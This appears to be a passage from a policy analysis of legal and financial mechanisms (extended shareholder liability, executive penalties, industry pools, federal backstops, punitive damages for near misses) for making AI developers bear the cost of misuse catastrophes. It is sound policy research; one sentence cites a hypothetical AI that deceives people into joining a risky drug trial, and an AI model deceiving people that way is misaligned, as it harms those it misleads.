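Extended shareholder liability is any rule that makes shareholders pay for a firm's harms beyond the value of their shares. Unlike catastrophe bonds, which lock up investors' money before any disaster, it lets shareholders keep their money unless the firm cannot pay. A legislature could apply the rule to every shareholder or only to those who control the firm, and could cap what they owe or leave it unlimited. It could also hold executives personally responsible for harm, putting their own money, freedom or careers at risk.

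### Unlimited liability in proportion to shares

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed pro rata liability, under which each shareholder would owe the same fraction of the unpaid damages as they own of the firm, with no upper limit. Under joint and several liability, the traditional rule for partnerships, victims can collect the whole shortfall from any one owner. Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, and two people with little money own the rest. If a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for, the investor owes $10 million under the pro rata rule and $200 million under the partnership rule.

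Their argument has five steps.

1. Limited liability encourages carelessness and too much investment in hazardous industries.
2. Lenders can charge more interest to a firm that might not repay them, but accident victims never agreed to the risk. Limited liability therefore makes sense for a firm's loans but not for damages.
3. Pro rata liability would not disrupt share trading, because each shareholder's bill depends only on their own shares. Nobody needs to investigate the other shareholders' wealth.
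4. Share prices would reflect the full harm a firm might do, and managers pay attention to share prices.
5. Defenders of limited liability should therefore have to justify it.

Some critics of step 4 say that shareholders in large companies have too little influence to be worth holding liable. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that this would also be a reason not to hold the company liable, since its shareholders bear that loss too.

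Shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard of an attack, so liability would fall on whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers first learned that claims were very likely, or when the firm dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. After a misuse catastrophe, managers might learn that claims were very likely before the public did, for example by finding the attacker's conversations in the company's records. Anyone who sold shares after the managers learned this would still be liable.

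### Collecting from shareholders

In the safeguard example, a $10 trillion catastrophe exceeds the developer's $1.5 trillion by $8.5 trillion, so shareholders would owe another $5.67 for each dollar their shares had been worth. Someone with $5,000 of shares would lose them and owe about $28,000 more. Many investors could pay this by selling other investments, but a pandemic might have reduced the value of those too.

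The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander objected that one state's courts might have no power over shareholders in another. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman reply that in 1901 and 1914 the Supreme Court let California apply its pro rata rule to out-of-state shareholders. They agree with Alexander that a federal law would work better and credit her with describing a plausible one.

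Joseph Grundfest, also a law professor, raised a more serious problem, which is that risky shares would end up with investors whom courts could not make pay. These investors would outbid others because they would not expect to bear the extra loss. *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) responds to each way Grundfest thought this could happen.

| How shareholders might avoid paying | Hansmann and Kraakman's answer |
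|---|---|
| The firm raises most of its money through convertible bonds and similar securities, leaving few ordinary shares | Courts treat those securities as shares if the firm used them to evade liability |
| A fund holds only the risky firm's shares and sells its own securities to investors | Courts bill the fund's investors |
| Small shareholders owe too little to be worth pursuing | Shareholders who refuse to pay also owe the costs of collection |
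| Foreign shareholders live where courts will not enforce the bill | At least 60% of the shareholders in risky industries must be within reach of American courts, unless the firm buys a great deal of insurance |

They admit that foreign shareholders are the hardest case and that the 60% figure is arbitrary. The insurance alternative would not help an AI developer, because insurers sell far too little coverage. Convertible securities would also cause disputes. Anthropic, for example, has raised money with convertible notes, and it would be hard to prove that a fast-growing company had chosen them to evade liability.

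A firm could also be bought by owners with few other assets who are willing to risk bankruptcy, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call "high rollers." The two scholars expect this mainly in businesses such as shipping, where an owner can borrow most of the price of a tanker and use the ship as collateral. A leading AI developer would be much harder to buy this way, because it costs far more and lenders could not easily resell most of what makes it valuable.

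### Effects on share markets

California imposed pro rata liability on shareholders from 1849 to 1931, evidently without severely damaging its industry. By 1844, England had almost 1,000 companies with unlimited liability, some with thousands of shareholders. These examples show that investors will buy shares without limited liability. They are weaker evidence of how investors would react to the possibility of an AI catastrophe, because damages large enough to bankrupt a public company were rare at the time.

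Without the safeguard, pro rata liability would cost the example developer's shareholders an average of $8.5 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the value of their shares. Investors would probably demand more than 0.6% in extra return to compensate for the small chance of a huge bill. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that raising money by selling shares would cost firms more, since the rule is meant to make investors count the harm. They also concede that investors would be less willing to hold large stakes in risky firms, leaving fewer shareholders with a strong reason to watch managers.

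### Double liability for bank shareholders

Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned a share with a par (face) value of $100 could owe up to another $100. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* reports that in the early 20th century, ten states had ordinary limited liability for the banks they chartered, Colorado had triple liability and California had unlimited liability. Shareholders of national banks, which the federal government chartered, had double liability in every state.

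*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) examines about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. It compares banks of similar size in neighboring states that belonged to the same Federal Reserve district but had different liability rules. The rate of distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency fundraising, was 29% higher among banks with limited liability. Closures alone were 20% more likely. The result held when the study used national banks to account for local economic conditions.

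Double liability may have kept banks open by reassuring depositors as well as by making shareholders more careful. Banks with limited liability seem to have lost more deposits, and a bank that loses its deposits can fail even if it made sound loans. Double liability could not have kept banks open simply by making them richer, because it gave a bank no extra money until the bank had failed.

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, found no evidence that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. They compared national banks with state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve System in New York, where both had double liability, and in New Jersey, where only the national banks did. From 1925 to 1929, banks with double liability did not hold significantly more cash or capital. During the Depression, banks with limited liability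 lost 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than banks with double liability. Anderson and colleagues suggest that depositors who felt protected watched their banks less closely, which may have offset the shareholders' greater caution.

Earlier evidence is mixed too. Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in widespread crises. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Grossman's state-level data for 1892 to 1930 show fewer failures under double liability in normal times but more during banking crises. Mitchener and Richardson's *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (2013) found that banks whose owners had extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital.

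*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) is the study most relevant to people who run companies. In 19th-century New England, new marital property laws reduced the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for bankers whose liability fell the most.

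On balance, the evidence suggests that owners and managers take more care when more of their own money is at stake, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for AI developers. Banks failed often enough for shareholders to take the danger seriously, while a misuse catastrophe may never have happened before. The offsetting effect that Anderson and colleagues describe should matter less for AI, because most potential victims are strangers to the developer and could not discipline it by withdrawing money.

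During the Depression, many shareholders received bills under double liability when they were already in financial trouble, and the resulting resentment helped persuade politicians to abolish the rule. An AI-enabled pandemic could also impoverish shareholders just before their bills arrived. If investors expected Congress to forgive what they owed, a similar rule would deter less from the start.

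### Doubling a developer's stake

Par value would be a useless basis for setting shareholders' liability at a modern developer. Hansmann and Kraakman noted in 1992 that most companies set par value at zero. If a company had 18 billion shares with a par value of a hundredth of a cent each, double liability would add only $1.8 million to what its owners could lose.

Some banks' rules based liability on the amount shareholders had paid in. This would work better, but Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, less than a tenth of its value when it went public. To double what owners could lose, a law would have to base liability on the shares' market value, averaged over a period before the attack so that the crash afterward did not reduce what they owed.

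The next table applies each rule to the developer with $1.5 trillion. The savings are how much the owners' expected yearly losses fall if the developer buys the $2 billion safeguard. The negligence figures again assume no causation defense.

| Rule | Most the owners could lose | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $1.5 trillion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
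| Double liability on $141 billion paid in | $1.64 trillion | $0.82 billion | $1.64 billion |
| Double liability on market value | $3 trillion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Triple liability on market value | $4.5 trillion | $2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Unlimited liability, if every shareholder pays | $10 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Double liability on market value makes the safeguard worth buying under negligence, where it removes all of the owners' expected liability, but not under strict liability, where it removes only half. Even under negligence, the safeguard would be worth its cost only if victims had at least a 67% chance of winning in court.

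Unlimited liability can work even if many shareholders never pay. Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth buying if the owners have at least $4 trillion to lose. The company's own value covers $1.5 trillion of this, so courts would need to collect only $2.5 trillion of the $8.5 trillion shortfall, or about 29%.

Unlimited liability also encourages spending $2 billion a year on the response program, which would halve the harm. Under double liability, the owners have no reason to pay for it, because they would lose the full $3 trillion either way. Under unlimited liability, each shareholder who can pay owes less when the harm is smaller, so the program becomes worthwhile if the holders of at least 40% of the shares can pay what they owe.

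These calculations assume that managers act on the average loss across all shareholders. If the investors who set the share price expect never to pay, the price will hardly reflect the extra liability, and managers who are guided by the price will have little reason to act differently. Grundfest's objection therefore applies to deterrence as well as compensation.

### Who the shareholders are

Anthropic's shareholders include its founders, employees, investment funds and technology companies, and none has a majority, according to Thairath Online. The investment platform Allocations lists the asset manager Fidelity and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors in its private funding rounds. Now that Anthropic is a public company, index funds can buy its shares.

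Technology companies are the most promising source of money. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. If Amazon owned 15% of the example developer, double liability on market value could cost it $225 billion beyond the value of its shares. Unlimited liability could cost it $1.3 trillion, but Trout found that Amazon had only hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets in 2025. Amazon would have good reason to ask about misuse filters before investing, or to reduce its stake.

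Index funds could pay much of what they owed because they own many other shares. If a fund had 2% of its money in the example developer, it would lose that 2% and owe about another 11% of its assets. But an index fund buys shares according to a formula, so its managers would not normally sell a developer's shares because the developer was careless. They could use their votes to press for more care, although founders with special voting shares might be able to outvote them.

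A sovereign wealth fund may have plenty of money but be hard to collect from. American law allows some suits against foreign governments over commercial activities, but a court would still need to find assets it could seize. A foreign government might also treat a bill for an American company's mistakes as a diplomatic dispute.

Founders and employees have the most influence over safety but could pay the smallest share of what they owed. A founder with 1% of the example developer would have $15 billion in shares and, under unlimited liability, owe $85 billion after the catastrophe. If nearly all the founder's wealth were in those shares, it would already be at risk under limited liability, and unlimited liability would put very little more at risk. Extended liability would therefore influence founders mainly through outside investors, who could demand more care before investing.

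### Parent companies and controlling owners

A narrower reform would make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries even where courts would not now pierce the corporate veil. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion group with a $500 billion AI subsidiary, this would raise the safeguard's yearly saving under strict liability from $0.25 billion to $2.5 billion, so the group would buy it.

Hansmann and Kraakman think a parent company could easily avoid such a rule. If the rule covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, the parent could sell 5% of a subsidiary's shares to the public. If it covered any company in which the parent held more than half the shares, the parent could keep 49% and still have effective control.

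LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, instead proposes a federal law that would make whoever actually controls a company liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, whether or not they own its shares. The law would cover the whole economy, but LoPucki names AI among the technologies that make limited liability more dangerous. Ordinary shareholders would keep their protection, and victims could usually collect through one lawsuit instead of thousands. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable and could not escape by selling the company before the harm appeared. To reach foreign owners, LoPucki would bar anyone with an unpaid judgment from doing business in the United States.

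This rule would make the most difference where a rich person or company controls the developer. For example, it could expose Elon Musk's other wealth to claims against xAI if a court found that he controlled the company. It would have little effect on a developer run by founders with few other assets. If the founders of the example developer had $50 billion outside the company, putting that money at risk would raise the safeguard's yearly saving by only $25 million under strict liability. The rule could also discourage rich companies from taking control of AI developers, since a minority investor without control would owe nothing.

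### Executives' own money

Executives decide what a company spends on safety, but the company pays for it. A personal penalty can therefore influence them even if it is tiny compared with the harm. In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, the law professor Timothy Glynn argues that making top corporate officers liable for their companies' torts deserves serious consideration.

Suppose an executive owns $150 million of shares in the example developer, or 0.01% of the company. Through those shares, the executive bears $200,000 a year of the safeguard's cost. Under strict liability, the safeguard also reduces the executive's expected loss on the shares by $75,000 a year. To make up the $125,000 difference, the law would have to put another $250 million of the executive's wealth at risk. In general, an executive would favor the safeguard only if the additional wealth at risk was at least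 1.67 times the value of their shares. A manager who had sold most of their shares and kept the proceeds might meet this condition, but a founder whose fortune was still in the company would not.

Hansmann and Kraakman expect personal liability to make some managers spend too much on safety or resign. They also warn that a manager with little wealth might accept a very high salary to run a reckless company, knowing that bankruptcy would limit any personal loss. Insurance could also weaken managers' incentive to prevent harm, unless the law barred companies from buying it for them.

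A clawback makes executives return pay they have already received. It would matter most for executives who had sold their shares, since they would otherwise have little to lose. Money that someone has spent or moved is hard to recover, so a company could instead hold back part of each year's pay until several years after a model's release. Aldunate and colleagues think their evidence from banks supports both approaches, because bank managers at the time typically owned many shares and so had much to lose under double liability.

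Making managers more careful need not stop useful investment. Koudijs and colleagues examined about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census to see whether cautious bankers held back the adoption of steam power, which required a large investment. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, whether the bankers had married before or after the new property laws. This is mildly reassuring about AI, though a bank loan could cause far smaller losses than a misuse catastrophe.

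### Prison and professional bans

Prison can deter someone who could never pay the damages, and insurance can't cover a prison sentence. The senators who called for liability for AI misuse in September 2026 wanted it to be criminal as well as civil. If the executive with $150 million of shares were certain to go to prison after a catastrophe, prison would have to seem as bad as losing $250 million to justify the safeguard. If there were only a 10% chance of conviction, it would have to seem as bad as losing $2.5 billion.

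Convictions could be rare because prosecutors must usually prove intent, knowledge or recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt. An executive who approved a weak filter after hearing conflicting advice might be careless but not guilty of a crime. Executives might also avoid asking for tests whose results could later be used against them.

A legislature can make some offenses easier to prove. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a grocery chain's president over food stored in a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to show that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent it. But he received only a small fine, and a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify for someone who had not knowingly done wrong.

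If convictions were easy to obtain, executives might become too cautious. They would face the whole punishment but receive only a small part of the benefit from a useful model, so they might withhold it even if its benefits far outweighed its risks. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that criminal penalties may be needed for serious offenses that are hard to detect, but consider penalties on individual managers too costly to replace the company's own liability.

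Prosecutors could also punish the wrong person. Many people contribute to the decision to release a model, and a company could give a safety officer formal responsibility without the power to delay the release. That officer might then go to prison for a decision the chief executive made. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the chief executive to approve each release personally, although the executive would still depend on information from others.

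A regulator could instead ban someone from working in the industry, which normally requires less proof than a criminal conviction. A ban would deter a young manager more than a billionaire ready to retire, and it might not stop anyone from working for a developer abroad. It might also add little to the damage a catastrophe had already done to the person's reputation. But it could deter a founder who cares more about building AI than about money, because it would take away that work.

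## Industry pools and government backstops

When a catastrophe costs more than a developer and its owners can pay, the law could make other AI companies or taxpayers pay the rest. American law already does this to some extent for nuclear accidents, and several proposals for AI borrow from it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electric companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The table shows the money available after one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

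| Source of money | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $15.8 billion, or $165.9 million per reactor |
| Further help, if Congress approves it | No set amount |

Insurance for a site averages about $1.5 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactor owners pay nothing toward the $15.8 billion until an accident has used up the site's insurance. They then owe the same amount for each reactor, up to $24.7 million per reactor a year, wherever the accident happened. Victims could therefore wait almost seven years for the full sum.

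The $16.3 billion total is also the limit on the industry's liability, and the act does not specify where further money would come from. In return for this limit, owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The coverage extends to theft and sabotage, so victims could be paid even if a criminal caused the accident.

This kind of pool gives victims a secure source of money but does little to deter carelessness. An owner that caused a $10 billion accident would pay victims $100 million per reactor, the same rate as the most careful owner in the country. The risk of losing its own plant might deter it more.

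Critics call the limit a subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Payments for an American accident have never exceeded a site's insurance. The costliest accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million.

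The insurers may do more for safety than the shared payments do, because they inspect plants and charge more for riskier ones. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This suggests that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data, although they risk only $500 million per site.

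### Trout's nuclear analogy

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers of the most capable models should have strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the company that supplied its computers. Limited liability here means a legal cap on what the developer owes, not the rule that protects shareholders. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

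Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. If the law set a cap well above the developer's assets and required insurance up to that cap, the developer would pay for more of the risk than it does now. Trout expects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, which would hold back a technology that may benefit many people. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

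Rising valuations have weakened this argument. When Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in mid-2025, a $200 billion limit would have raised the amount it could be made to pay. For the developer with $1.5 trillion, the same limit would cut the safeguard's yearly saving under strict liability from $0.75 billion to $0.1 billion. To exceed the value of every large developer, the limit would have to be about $4 trillion, but insurers cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A lower limit would face the same objection as Price-Anderson's, because it would excuse rich developers from damages they could have paid.

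Whether care stops increasing at $200 billion depends on which precautions are available. At that limit, a filter that halved the risk of catastrophe for $50 million a year would be worth buying, but the $2 billion safeguard would not.

Strict liability would make it easier for victims of misuse to win lawsuits, but exclusive liability is hard to transfer from nuclear power to AI. A reactor has one operator, whereas an attacker might use several companies' models, and a court would have to decide which developer was responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. If Congress solved these problems, Trout's plan would improve compensation, but it would improve deterrence only for developers worth less than the cap.

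### Sharing the bill among rivals

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe, the other leading developers should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state funds that use other insurers' money to pay a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue.

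Suppose five developers each have $1.5 trillion, and each creates the risk in the safeguard example. If one of them causes a $10 trillion catastrophe, it loses its $1.5 trillion and the other four owe the remaining $8.5 trillion. They have only $6 trillion between them, so all five go bankrupt. Victims could collect up to $7.5 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion.

The developer at fault loses no more than before. Under strict liability, the safeguard still saves it only $0.75 billion a year, so it would not spend $2 billion on it. But its four rivals now have $6 trillion at stake in its decision, and the safeguard would save them $3 billion a year.

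If all five firms bought the safeguard, each would spend $2 billion a year and reduce its expected losses by $3.75 billion. But a firm would do even better by going without while the others bought it, because it would save $2 billion and add only $0.75 billion to its expected losses. Any gain in deterrence therefore has to come from rivals pressing each other to buy the safeguard.

Sharing liability also gives developers a reason to limit the damage. The response program that halves the harm is worth nothing to a developer with $1.5 trillion that is liable alone, because it would lose everything either way. Under Friedman's plan, the program would reduce the four rivals' losses from $6 trillion to $3.5 trillion, an expected saving of $2.5 billion a year, which is more than its $2 billion cost.

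A legislature might cap what each rival could owe, to keep one company's mistake from bankrupting the industry. The five developers would still gain from agreeing to buy the safeguard if the cap were more than $625 billion each. Friedman also acknowledges that the plan has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. In this example, the agreement would be worthwhile only if victims had at least a 53% chance of winning.

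Friedman's formula would not reward a developer for building a better misuse filter, because the filter does not change the developer's computing power or the size of its models. If the filter attracted customers, the extra revenue could even increase the developer's share. The formula could include safety test results, but someone would have to run the tests.

### Whether rivals could police each other

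A developer can test a competitor's public model by trying to get dangerous help from it, but cannot see how the competitor monitors accounts or what its unreleased models can do. Closer inspection could expose trade secrets, and an attacker who obtained the details of a filter could use them to get around it. An independent inspector would reduce these problems. Friedman suggests that developers might agree to outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done while competing for clients.

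Nuclear power provides some evidence on whether shared liability makes companies watch each other. Congress made reactor owners liable for each other's accidents in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners had no effective system for policing themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then began inspecting plants and sharing good practices. In one case it told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

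Peer pressure can evidently be powerful, but shared liability alone did not produce it. Four years was a short trial, though, and reactor owners have far less at stake than developers would under Friedman's plan. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, so they are less likely than reactor owners to trust each other with sensitive information. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could be a start but has a very long way to go.

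American antitrust law could also get in the way, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge many such agreements by the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably pass this test, but suggests writing an exemption into the law to remove doubt.

An agreement to share tests of misuse filters seems fairly safe from legal challenge under the existing rule. An agreement to delay new models would be easier to challenge, since customers would have to wait for better products, but it would do more to slow a race between developers. The exemption is therefore most useful for agreements to delay. If Congress made the exemption too broad, the largest developers could use safety standards to keep smaller competitors out.

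### Moral hazard in a shared scheme

A developer might take less care if it expected rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the developer has lost everything it owns, which would leave the developer's incentives unchanged. Friedman also points out that the plan would move the cost of a judgment-proof company's risks from the public to companies with some ability to prevent them.

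Friedman is reluctant to require bankruptcy in every case, because a failed developer's staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company. The law could instead make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum. If that sum were $500 billion, the safeguard would save the developer at fault $0.25 billion a year instead of $0.75 billion. Friedman would treat the rivals' payments as loans to the developer, which would restore its incentive to adopt the safeguard only to the extent that it could repay them.

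Friedman adds that rivals would watch a company more closely if they thought the scheme had made it reckless, but they would still need access to its systems and some way to make it change.

### When AI shares fall together

An industry pool would shrink just as victims needed it. If the attack halved the value of every AI company, the four rivals would have $3 trillion to pay with instead of $6 trillion. They would also have to sell shares or borrow when investors were least willing to fund them. Spreading payments over many years, as Price-Anderson does, would make bankruptcy less likely but delay compensation to victims.

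Companies with large businesses outside AI would lose less of their value and could end up paying most of the bill, which would give them another reason to move their AI work into subsidiaries. Developers might also try to stay just below the threshold for joining the pool. Under Price-Anderson, for example, reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared payments, so a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere.

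The fall in share prices would do less damage to deterrence. The rivals would lose $3 trillion in the crash and up to $3 trillion more through the pool, so they would still have up to $6 trillion at stake. But they already risk the loss from a crash without any new law. If that risk has not persuaded them to inspect each other as nuclear operators do, the additional loss through the pool might not either.

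### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, but gather data on AI incidents before setting its terms. In one version it describes, private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund pays up to the low tens of billions, and the government pays for losses beyond that. CSIS wants companies to keep a financial stake in preventing these losses.

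A $30 billion industry fund would cover 0.3% of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe. The effect on deterrence would depend on whether the developer had to use up its own assets before the government paid. The table compares the possibilities for a strictly liable developer with $1.5 trillion in assets, assuming that companies keep their value and the government pays in full.

| Arrangement | Most the developer could pay | Safeguard's yearly saving to the developer | Most victims could receive |
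|---|---|---|---|
| No pool or backstop | $1.5 trillion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Friedman's plan, with five developers | $1.5 trillion | $0.75 billion, plus $3 billion for its rivals | $7.5 trillion |
| Backstop that replaces all liability above $30 billion | $30 billion | $15 million | $10 trillion |
| Backstop that pays after the developer's assets run out | $1.5 trillion | $0.75 billion | $10 trillion |

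Either kind of backstop would greatly improve compensation but would not increase deterrence by itself. A backstop that replaced liability above $30 billion would remove 98% of the developer's existing incentive to buy the safeguard. This is a serious danger because CSIS's template, Price-Anderson, limits liability.

The government could attach conditions to its support. Trout and colleagues suggest requiring stronger security and more openness from developers, while Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging them fees based on risk. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These scores would help insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and private evaluators could not produce them.

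CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which events would qualify, how large the losses would have to be and which official would decide. It proposes to cover "foundation model failure," meaning a failure of a general-purpose AI model. That wording could exclude misuse, because a model that answers an attacker's question about a virus may be working much as its developer built it. The law would therefore need to mention misuse explicitly.

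### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Terrorism insurance is a closer precedent for deliberate attacks. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of coverage. Some airlines and builders stopped work because they could no longer get the insurance their lenders required.

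The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to the terrorism market by promising federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against attacks, including cyberattacks, that the treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. Britain had created a similar program, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army, and in 2018 extended it to physical damage from cyberterrorism.

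Such a program could compensate insured victims of an AI-assisted attack even if nobody could prove that a particular model had contributed. This is an important advantage over Price-Anderson and Friedman's plan, which both depend on establishing who is responsible. But uninsured victims would still need other help, and a program that paid victims' insurers would give developers no additional reason to prevent an attack.

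The American program also charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that this has led to more moral hazard among insurers than in similar programs in other developed countries. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy."

A backstop could also prevent some of the economic damage that follows an attack. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. Keeping insurance available would help businesses that had nothing to do with the attack, but it would not make the developer more careful.

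### When companies expect a rescue

Even without a formal backstop, developers may expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard." A government cannot convincingly promise to let an essential industry collapse, and Trout thinks American politicians in both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security.

A rescue weakens deterrence when it lets owners keep something they would otherwise have lost. Suppose investors expect to keep a fifth of a developer's value after a catastrophe. The developer would then have to be worth $2.5 trillion, instead of $2 trillion, for buying the safeguard to make financial sense under negligence. Government payments made directly to victims would not weaken deterrence if the developer still owed the full damages and the government could recover what it had spent.

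Rescues can also take less visible forms, such as cheap loans, government contracts or free help containing the damage. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services, but Trout found in a brief review that they received little lasting charity. An AI catastrophe could similarly lead to harsh regulation instead of a bailout, and developers who expected that would have more reason to be careful.

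An explicit backstop could reduce charity hazard if its terms were strict. Trout notes that concern about this hazard led the United States to phase out the government's original indemnity for reactor owners and make the industry bear more of the risk. For AI, Congress could require that shareholders lose everything before any public money kept a developer open. This would work only if investors believed that a future Congress would enforce the rule during a crisis.

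## Charges that fall due before a catastrophe

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay a charge equal to the expected harm. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay for only a tenth of the harm, but it could easily pay a tax equal to the expected harm of $10,000. In the safeguard example, the catastrophe would cost more than six times the developer's $1.5 trillion, but the expected harm is $10 billion a year, less than 1% of the $1.5 trillion.

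Courts could charge for the risk when a smaller incident reveals it, or the government could collect a regular fee. A regulator could also require the safeguard. If violations were certain to be detected, the penalty for not having it would only have to exceed the safeguard's $2 billion cost.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensating the victim. Weil wants courts to award them after a near miss, so that the developer pays for having risked a harm too large to compensate. Suppose hackers use a model to cut off power to a small town, and a patient on a ventilator dies. Compensation for the family might be a few million dollars. Under Weil's proposal, the court would add a much larger sum if the same model could easily have helped the hackers black out a whole region.

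In the safeguard example, a catastrophe would leave $8.5 trillion of harm that the developer could not pay for. Without the safeguard, the expected unpaid harm is

0.1% × $8.5 trillion = $8.5 billion a year.

If one chargeable near miss is likely every two years, each should cost the developer $17 billion in punitive damages, which it could pay. The safeguard would halve the risk. If it also halved the expected awards, it would save the developer $4.25 billion a year, on top of the $0.75 billion it already saves under strict liability. The total of $5 billion equals the full reduction in expected harm, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

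The saving would shrink if victims often lost in court. If the developer had a 30% chance of losing each case, it would save only $1.5 billion, less than the safeguard costs. Courts could correct for this by raising the award to about $57 billion per near miss, but raising the award after a catastrophe would achieve nothing.

Near misses also have to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He thinks 10 near misses per catastrophe would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. The table applies this to the safeguard example, in which a catastrophe happens on average once in 1,000 years.

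| Near misses per catastrophe | Average time between near misses | Punitive damages for each | Could the developer with $1.5 trillion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | $8.5 billion | Yes |
| 500 | 2 years | $17 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 100 years | $850 billion | Only if investors would buy new shares |
| 5 | 200 years | $1.7 trillion | No |

In the AXRP interview, Weil added that near misses need not happen for developers to take care, as long as a statute sets out the rule in advance and they expect to pay if a near miss occurs. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought ten cases would work much better than one because juries' errors would average out, and Weil agreed that more cases would help.

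This scheme is meant to deter misuse, and it would not build up a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe, because punitive damages usually go to the person who sued.

### Whether misuse gives warning

Weil's main examples involve an AI that acts against its users' wishes, such as one that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial. Misuse differs because the size of the harm depends on the attacker as well as the model. Attacks on computer systems vary widely in size, so a small blackout is a plausible warning of a large one. Biological attacks have been much rarer. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and sickened 751 people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. If a chargeable biological incident happened once every 20 years, each would have to cost the developer $170 billion.

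Even those attacks would have been poor warnings of a pandemic. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and an attacker who can grow it may be far from able to engineer a contagious virus. A virus that spreads easily might kill millions the first time anyone released it, with no smaller outbreak beforehand.

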